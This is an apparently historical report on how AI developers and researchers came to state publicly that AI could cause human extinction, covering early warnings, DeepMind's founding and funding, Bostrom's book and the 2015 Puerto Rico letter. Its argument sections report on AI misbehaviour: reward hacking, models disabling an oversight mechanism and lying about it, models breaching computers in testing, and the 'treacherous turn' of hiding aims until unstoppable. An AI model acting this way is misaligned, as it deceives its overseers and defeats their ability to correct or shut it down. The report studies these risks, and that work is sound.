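# How AI developers came to acknowledge extinction risk in public

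## What it means for a developer to acknowledge extinction risk

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their chief executives signed a one-sentence statement to that effect in May 2023. More warnings came from inside the industry in September 2026, and *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported some of them.

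The same companies are racing one another to build stronger systems, though a firm that thought its product might kill everyone might be expected to stop making it. Some observers take the warnings as honest alarm, and others as salesmanship or an attempt to steer regulation. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies have to gain. Any answer depends on exactly what each speaker said, and the vocabulary is ambiguous.

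### Terms

An AI developer acknowledges extinction risk when the company, its leaders or its staff say publicly that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable loss. The statements that matter most come from frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

In this report, extinction risk means the chance that AI causes the death of every human. Even a disease that killed nine people in ten would not be extinction. Existential risk is a broader term. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, extends it to any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and compares such an outcome to a life sentence in prison. This would include a future in which people survived but an AI system held power over them permanently. So a warning about existential risk is not always a warning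 that everyone will die.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A single AGI system could do the work of an accountant, a translator and a programmer about as well as they do. Definitions vary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, sets a higher threshold of "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task, including chemistry, negotiation and military planning. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not count, because it can only play chess.

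Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a mundane example of its failure. Researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of tomato plants that looked unwatered. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, which stopped it from seeing any dry plants, and it stopped watering.

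The last term, p(doom), is slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will lead to extinction or a similar catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent may mean the chance that everyone is dead by 2100, or the chance that people lose control of their future at some unstated date. Such estimates are older than the slang. The Future of Humanity Institute gave 10 to 20 per cent as a typical estimate of existential risk from all sources this century, and warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment.

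### The argument that AI could end humanity

Most of the warnings rest on one argument, which runs in five steps.

1. Developers will build AI systems that are more capable than people, and will let them act on their own, because a system that can carry out a long plan unsupervised is worth a great deal of money.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that differ from those their developers intended.
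3. Whatever a system's aims are, it will usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and controls more resources.
4. Developers have no reliable way to find the wrong aims before they release the system, or to correct them afterwards if the system resists.
5. A system that outmatches people and competes with them for control will win, and people may not survive the result.

The second step has the most laboratory evidence. Training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from more than one aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and the researchers could not have discovered this from its training record.

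Philosophers call the third step instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. An agent cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so even a coffee-fetching agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds a premise the argument needs, the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals. Without this premise, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and do it.

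An AI system would not have to hate people to cause their extinction. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. It saw the danger in indifference, since people need scarce resources to stay alive and an AI system might use those resources for something else. Tarsney mentions a second way that loss of control could lead to extinction, which is that a system might kill people so that they could never threaten its power. Both are additions to the main argument, which supports only the claim that humanity could lose power, so the case for existential risk is somewhat stronger than the case for extinction.

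The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the argument into six claims, each conditional on the ones before: that powerful, goal-directed systems become feasible by 2070, that there are strong incentives to build them, that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, that some misaligned systems seek power over people, that this leads to the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The probability that all six are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. Assigning 90 per cent to every claim gives 53 per cent overall, 80 per cent gives 26 per cent, and 50 per cent gives less than 2 per cent. This partly explains how informed people who accept the same argument can report very different values of p(doom).

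Thorstad disputes the third step, arguing that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, much less pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An argument that ordinary misalignment would lead to catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI system would care about almost nothing except its main goal. Thorstad doubts that this is true of language models, which learn a good deal about morality from human text. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that is ordered to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone on Earth tumours in order to run trials. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible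 reasons.

A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do once it has tools and a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, though people had switched off some of the guardrails. These episodes are far less serious than an attempt to take power over humanity, but they are evidence against treating a model's ability to talk well about morality as a safeguard.

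Tarsney takes a middle position. Tarsney proves versions of the claim that power, suitably defined, is useful more often than not to an agent whose goals are unknown and treated as drawn at random. But in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals, so the result is less useful for prediction than it seems. It is more useful when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, which is the case the warnings are about. Even so, Tarsney is unsure how much weight the full argument deserves, because alignment may turn out not to be so hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same split in the field, where some researchers think extinction is plausible and others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time.

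### Misuse by people

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what its user asks. The usual example is an engineered disease. Few people have the expertise to design, grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, and an AI system could supply some of it to a state or small group that wanted to cause mass death. Successful alignment does not remove this danger, because a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a murderous one unless its developers build in refusals. *Misalignment or misuse? (2025)* presents misalignment and misuse as two sides of a dilemma.

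The evidence on biological weapons is more concrete, but it concerns smaller harms than extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Results are mixed on whether such help brings a novice closer to a working weapon, and an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials. A pathogen that killed everyone, including its makers, would be even harder to make.

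### How much a statement concedes

Acknowledgements of extinction risk differ in strength. The weakest grants only that extinction is possible, which a person can say while privately putting the odds at one in a million. A speaker who calls the risk "meaningful" makes a stronger claim, but still gives no probability that a listener can check. In September 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used that word to describe the risk of an irreversible loss of control (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

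A stronger statement is that the risk deserves priority over other concerns. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, calls for reducing the risk to be "a global priority". It doesn't specify who should act or how much anyone should spend.

Some speakers also give a probability, which can be compared with their earlier statements and with their company's actions. No aviation authority would license an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, so a developer who gives that figure for the death of everyone should explain why the company's work is still justified. Speakers often don't define the outcome they are assigning a probability to, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

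The most demanding step is to give something up to reduce the risk, by delaying a product, diverting staff and computing power to safety work, or accepting a law that could stop a release. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold of dangerous knowledge about weapons. This was a modest sacrifice, since the product still went on sale. When a chief executive says that the whole industry should slow down, the sacrifice is hypothetical until the executive's own company gives something up. Speakers do not always take these steps in order. A founder can state an alarming probability of extinction without changing anything, and a company can take precautions without ever publishing a probability.

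The significance of an acknowledgement also depends on whether it appears in a personal statement or a company document. A founder's personal view commits no one else at the company. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 but wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been then. A company document, such as a charter or a safety policy, states the organisation's position and remains in place after the person who drafted it leaves, so outsiders can hold the company to it until the company rewrites it.

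Sworn testimony carries a legal penalty for lying, though a witness may answer only what the questioner asks. Every signatory to a joint statement has to accept the same words, which favours short, general texts, so a signatory may believe more than the statement says. Some private remarks become public later, typically when a lawsuit discloses emails. Because these were not written for the public, the fear in them is harder to dismiss as publicity, but the writers may have been trying to win over an investor or a recruit. Until it is disclosed, such a remark is evidence of belief but not yet an acknowledgement.

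### Warnings older than the industry

The idea that AI could threaten humanity is older than the companies now developing it. Turing (1951), in the BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, observed that a machine might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the upper hand by cutting the power at strategic moments, Turing thought, the species would feel humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, noted that checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. He argued that a machine might act too fast for its operators to learn in time that they should turn it off, so they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired. Wiener warned that a machine that learned to fight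 from war games with badly chosen rules might win on points while sacrificing national survival. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker with Turing, reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good wrongly thought such a machine more likely than not before the year 2000. He welcomed the prospect, writing in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on building one early. He added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often leave out that condition, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine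 may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in that first sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines from taking over.

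## 2000 to 2014: research institutes make the case and DeepMind's founders accept it

Few working AI researchers took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in the decades after he published it. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, discussed the long-term future of AI and recorded "overall skepticism" about the prospect, but its members agreed that more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems would be useful. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, concluded that mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to the danger before January 2015, when many of them signed an open letter from a conference in Puerto Rico. Until then, most arguments about the danger came from three small institutes, and few of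 the people making them were experts in machine learning.

### Three small institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He first intended it to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Within a few years he came to think that such a system would probably be lethal unless its builders worked out beforehand how to give it the right goals, and he turned the institute to that problem. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, was an important donor.

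The institute's researchers drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, so a programmer who tries to write them down will probably leave out something that matters. Some people close to the institute thought it overstated the danger. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had worked with it, rejected its view that anyone who built AGI would very probably end the human race. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued instead that developers might build powerful systems that only analyse and advise before they built ones that act on their own, which would change the situation for anyone preparing for the danger.

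The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. The institute mostly produced academic papers. It used a broad definition of existential risk that Bostrom had first published in 2002. The wording in Bostrom (2009) refers to the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. If machines killed all humans and then flourished, intelligent life from Earth would survive, and whether that counted as an existential disaster would depend on what one thought of the machines' future.

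In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he put in close to $200,000 at the start, and the centre's 20-odd researchers also studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons. Tallinn called those other subjects "gateway drugs", since someone who came in worried about the climate might also come to worry about AI. He was pairing AI with better-known dangers to win people over, years before the 2023 extinction statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

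All three institutes were small. GiveWell put MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557 and the Oxford institute's 2013 budget at about $1 million, and had no figure for the Cambridge centre, which was too new. The companies were already spending far more. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction around the end of 2012 in which Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. That is about twenty times the MIRI and Oxford figures combined.

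### From a doctoral thesis to DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, was a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and concluded that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made this forecast more than two decades earlier and still held it. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

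Legg's thesis was about AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. Hutter had built it by joining a theory of ideal prediction to a theory of decisions, according to the university's notice of the thesis defence (USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count most. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all of them. No real computer can do this. The thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), examines when such agents behave optimally and how closely a real machine could approach them, and ends with the implications of superintelligence for the world.

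AIXI pursues whatever reward its designer chooses, wise or foolish, with equal skill. *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper by Armstrong from the Oxford institute, therefore used it as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal. So the kind of mathematics that Legg studied to understand intelligence also supported the orthogonality thesis, one of the premises of the case for extinction risk.

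Legg's thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm, but he did not share the institute's strategy. In a 2009 blog post he wrote that the institute seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, had any chance of being safe. He thought that relying on a single, tightly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would shift its effort to making that team's design as safe as possible. Safety researchers and AI companies have disagreed ever since about whether safety work has to come before the system is built or can be done alongside it.

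In the same year Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and had designed computer games. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. Hassabis had run the company for 16 years when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that he was handing over day-to-day control.

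### The first investors

DeepMind's founders found their first large investor through the Singularity Institute. According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Hassabis, who knew that Thiel loved chess, spent a year preparing for the conversation. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, gave a similar account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. He said the two men met in 2010 at the institute's Singularity conference in San Francisco. Hassabis talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of his company, and Thiel invited him to pitch the company at his home the next day. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Mallaby put their share at half the company. Thiel's partners later stopped investing because they could see no product.

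Tallinn invested because he was afraid of the technology. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he had been sceptical of the argument until March 2009, when he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Fortune (2020) instead traces his alarm to his experience as a DeepMind investor. Tallinn's own version fits the dates better, since DeepMind did not exist in March 2009.

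Tallinn explained his strategy as a wish to "displace money that doesn't care". On this view, a promising AI company will find funding anyway, so it is better for the money to come from someone who will press for safety. He also became a director of DeepMind, according to his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Commenting on an online post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he clarified that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent. A shareholder of that size can ask questions but can't block a sale. By 2023 he considered the plan a failure.

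In Elon Musk's case, the developer persuaded the investor. Hassabis met Musk about two years after winning over Thiel, for lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of that, and that he soon invested to be closer to the technology. Mallaby adds that Musk tried to buy the company outright, and that Hassabis refused because Musk lacked the computing power. The remark shows that Hassabis would raise the danger in private by about 2012, but it was also a good way to interest a rich investor who worried about human survival.

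### Legg's 2011 interview

In 2011 Alexander Kruel emailed questions about AI risk to a long list of scientists to find out how academics saw the subject. Kruel was a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had started. Legg's reply is the earliest clear acknowledgement of extinction risk by a founder of a leading AI company. Few readers could have seen it that way at the time, because Kruel's introduction described Legg by his thesis and his prize and did not mention DeepMind, which was a year old and little known.

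Kruel first asked Legg by what years he saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no war or disaster delayed it. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. At the end of the year he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged, and described it as a lopsided curve with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Most AI researchers dismissed such dates. Legg told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in neural networks, had both thought him "pretty crazy". They changed their minds in 2023.

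The next question asked for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI", where "negative" meant human extinction and "extremely negative" meant human suffering. Legg replied that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between this happening within a year of something like human-level AI and within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

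This is narrower than a p(doom). Kruel asked only about AI that was badly done, so the overall risk also depends on how likely that is. If the chance were one in five, Legg's range would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent. His odds also covered only extinction within about a year of human-level AI, leaving out anything slower. Still, even the bottom of his range is a very high chance of killing everyone, and he had just started a company to build the technology. The width of the range shows how uncertain he was. He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, and wrote that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people "would do so pretty efficiently".

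Kruel also asked which existential risk would do the most damage to Legg's long-term goals if nobody acted to reduce it. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he added that he knew little about pathogens. The comparison between AI and pandemics therefore goes back to this first acknowledgement.

Some of his other answers were less alarming. He expected the developers of a human-level system to raise it well above human level themselves before it began to improve itself. He thought self-improvement might then go very fast or might prove impossible. Asked whether developers should learn to make AI provably friendly before they built AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could yet say how such a system would work, and abstract analysis without that knowledge would be "very shaky". He later led a safety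 team at DeepMind, and by 2023 he put the chance of solving the alignment problem by 2028 at 70 per cent.

When Kruel asked about public awareness of the risk, Legg answered that it was too low, but he feared what would happen when it rose. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Part of this came true within five years, when Musk, who thought Google's leadership too complacent about the danger, helped to found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. A developer who shared Legg's fear would also have a reason to keep quiet. Legg himself made no other public statement of comparable weight for many years, though he signed the extinction statement in 2023.

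### The sale to Google

At the end of the interview, Legg said that one sign of approaching human-level AI would be a machine that learned to play a very wide range of games from raw perception and carried its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind later built a system that learned to play Atari video games such as Space Invaders and Breakout. The system had to learn each game afresh, so it met only part of Legg's test, but a demonstration made Larry Page, Google's chief executive, want to buy DeepMind.

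Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The auction for Hinton's group changed his mind, because it showed how much the largest companies would pay for researchers. He and his co-founders would sell only if nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw its AGI technology. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered the founders a larger payout, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept the conditions. Google accepted them and paid about $650 million in early 2014.

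The founders may have turned down more money to get an oversight board, a kind of sacrifice few later signatories of warnings have made. But Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had gone to Zuckerberg mainly to hurry Google along. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis tested Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, found him just as excited about those as about AI, and decided that he wasn't serious. Hassabis may therefore have preferred Google whatever Facebook said about the conditions, which would make the sacrifice smaller.

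The promise of a board brought new attention to Legg's interview. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014), a summary of a Huffington Post report, called his words an "ominous prediction" and set them beside the news that Google had just bought the company he helped found. It repeated his statement that human extinction would probably occur eventually, but left out what he said next, about the difference between one year and a million. The omission makes a remark about the very long run look like a forecast about AI.

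Google never announced who sat on the ethics board, and little is known about its work beyond its first meeting, held near Musk's office at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, about eighteen months after the sale. Musk helped to start a competitor before the end of that year. There is no public sign that the board ever stopped or changed a project. The founders had little power to enforce their terms because Google owned the whole company, and a board responsible for AGI has little to do while the owner considers AGI some way off. The ban on military use did not last. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who resigned in 2026, described trying and failing to stop Google from opening its models to almost any use by the US Department of War.

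### Did the institutes persuade the founders?

Tallinn is the clearest case of persuasion. He changed his mind after talking to Yudkowsky and spent a large part of his fortune accordingly. The evidence of persuasion is weaker for DeepMind's founders. Before he began his doctorate, Legg expected human-level AI by 2028, and he wanted to build it. By 2009 he knew the Singularity Institute's argument and accepted its premise that AGI could be extremely dangerous, but he rejected its remedy. The institute may well have made him more aware of the danger, but it did not give him his interest in AGI or talk him out of building it.

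Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens. Mallaby's biography, according to a LessWrong *Book review*, presents him as a pure scientist who hopes to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. In this account, he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who determines the outcome of a conflict between two intelligent species. The danger of AGI would not put off a man with that ambition, and might add to the appeal. He told Mallaby that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing just outside DeepMind's first office, which he found fitting because he saw DeepMind as a new Manhattan Project.

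Mallaby also observed that every early AI lab began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity". This may have had more to do with who believed in AGI at the time than with the institutes converting the whole industry. In 2010 most AI researchers thought AGI too remote to be worth building or fearing. The few who thought it was close had reason to do both, and they went to the same conferences and read the same forums. DeepMind then hired for the same outlook. Legg used to tell job applicants how soon AGI might come and what it might do, to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim said that talking to Legg made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job of chief operating officer.

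The founders also drew a conclusion that the Singularity Institute had not intended from its argument. According to Metz and colleagues, they believed that because they understood the risks, they were uniquely placed to protect the world from them. Suleyman saw no contradiction, since the aim was to reduce the technology's harms without giving up its benefits. Anyone who reasons this way can accept the whole case for extinction risk and become more determined to build AGI first.

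In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, Yudkowsky said he had never held out much hope of approaching some random AGI project on the verge of destroying the world and giving it results that would make its system safe. He reached DeepMind's three founders early, when they needed money, and the only help he is known to have given them is an introduction to Thiel. Mallaby said that Hassabis had "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. If that is right, the Singularity Institute's largest effect on DeepMind was to help it get started.

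## 2014 to 2018: from Bostrom's book to OpenAI's charter

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind. The book, a long and dense work of philosophy, became a bestseller. Its readers included Musk and Sam Altman, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator. By the end of 2015, both men had publicly warned that AI could end humanity, and they had founded OpenAI to develop the technology.

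### What Bostrom's book added

Most of the ideas in Bostrom's book were old. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), credits him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academic life. He set out the arguments that Good and the Singularity Institute had made clearly enough that newcomers could follow them and opponents could point to the step they thought was wrong.

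Good had argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but he gave no way to think about its speed. Bostrom did so with two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

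While people do all the work of improving the system, optimisation power changes slowly. Once the system does most of that work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If the two rise in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, intelligence grows by only a constant amount in each period. The formula could not predict anything until someone measured both optimisation power and recalcitrance, and nobody had. But it made clear that people who disagreed about a sudden takeoff were disagreeing about how those two quantities would change.

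Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so AI researchers might make slow progress for decades without alarming anyone and then find themselves one step from something far beyond human ability.

Bostrom called the task of making a superintelligent system do what people want the control problem, and he worried that solving it would take longer than building the system. He argued that a long record of good behaviour in a confined setting would not show that a system was safe to release. A system with the wrong aims would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because its developers would switch it off if it misbehaved. It would act on its real aims only when nobody could stop it, which Bostrom named the treacherous turn.

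Holden Karnofsky had hoped that developers would first build systems that only analyse and advise. Bostrom was unsure that this would be safer, since processes that pursue goals might arise inside a system built only to answer questions. He also gave the example of Eurisko, a program that met its goal in a way its designer would not have chosen. In 1981 it taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches and won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. After the organisers changed the rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships.

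Many AI researchers were unimpressed by Bostrom's book. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another prominent researcher said that he did not worry about the risk for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni granted that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's questions, but disagreed largely about when. Bostrom himself wrote that many points in the book were probably wrong.

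### Musk and Hawking in 2014

Musk already knew the argument, since Hassabis had explained it to him at lunch about two years earlier. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and compared developing it to summoning a demon.

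The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because people are limited by slow biological evolution and could not compete. He had first warned of this in May, in a newspaper article written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article appeared about two months before Bostrom's book, although Khatchadourian describes Hawking as echoing the book.

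Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI developer in 2014, though Musk had owned shares in DeepMind. Their warnings reached far more people than the research institutes had, but AI researchers could easily dismiss them because they came from outside the field.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Earlier in 2014, Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. It held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute, Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge supported the event. Most of the eleven members of the scientific committee came from AI research. Four worked for Google: Peter Norvig, a director of research, and all three founders of DeepMind. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was also a member.

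The organisers invited no journalists, and nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. On the Sunday afternoon the participants discussed the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Legg sat on the panel with Yudkowsky. Questions in the programme included what outcomes were likely and whether anyone could contain the resulting system. Legg had put his odds of extinction in writing in 2011, and he now discussed the same subject in front of his peers, but the rules kept his remarks private. Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who would co-found OpenAI within the year, also attended.

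Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, since safety researchers and AI researchers seldom met. Tegmark said that by the time of Bostrom's session, people were ready to listen to each other. The AI field's panel on the subject had ended in scepticism six years before. Since then, neural networks had improved so quickly at tasks such as recognising images that some researchers were less sure what was impossible.

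The public result was an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) gives its full text and says more than 70 people had signed by 11 January. They included the three DeepMind founders, half a dozen other Google staff, Horvitz, Russell, and Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific society. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk signed too.

Some of the signatories feared extinction, but the letter does not mention death, catastrophe or superintelligence. It describes steady progress in AI and potential benefits that might include the end of disease and poverty. It calls for research on how to enjoy them "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and its firmest sentence is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached list of research priorities, which Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) attributes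 to Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute, went further and discussed how people might lose control of very capable systems. But the DeepMind founders signed the letter rather than the list, and both Yudkowsky and a researcher who thought his fears absurd could sign the letter, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they believed about extinction.

The letter brought money into the field. Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That was more than four times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Bostrom's institute helped judge the grant proposals and later received $1.5 million from Musk.

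Speakers were just as careful at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London later that year. Khatchadourian watched Bostrom avoid talking about existential risk. Hassabis told the audience that DeepMind would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, including disease and climate change. Near the end of the meeting, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he did the research if he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Asked whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He did not expect such a machine before 2070.

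### Altman's two blog posts

Altman was much blunter in two posts he published on his personal blog in early 2015. People who think the developers are sincere often cite these posts, partly because he had no AI company at the time. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "Probably" applies to the ranking, and he gave no figure for the chance of extinction, so a reader cannot tell whether he thought extinction was likely or only more likely to come from AI than from anything else.

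Altman compared AI with an engineered virus that has a long incubation period and a high death rate. He thought the virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human, whereas a superhuman machine could. Legg had named the same two dangers in the same order. Extinction risk is the probability that a disaster occurs multiplied by the probability that it then leaves no survivors. To take invented figures, a virus with a 50 per cent chance of appearing and a one in 1,000 chance of then killing everyone poses an extinction risk of one in 2,000. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and a 10 per cent chance of then killing everyone, its risk is one in 100, or twenty times as high. Altman's ranking depends on a calculation of this kind, but he never supplied the numbers.

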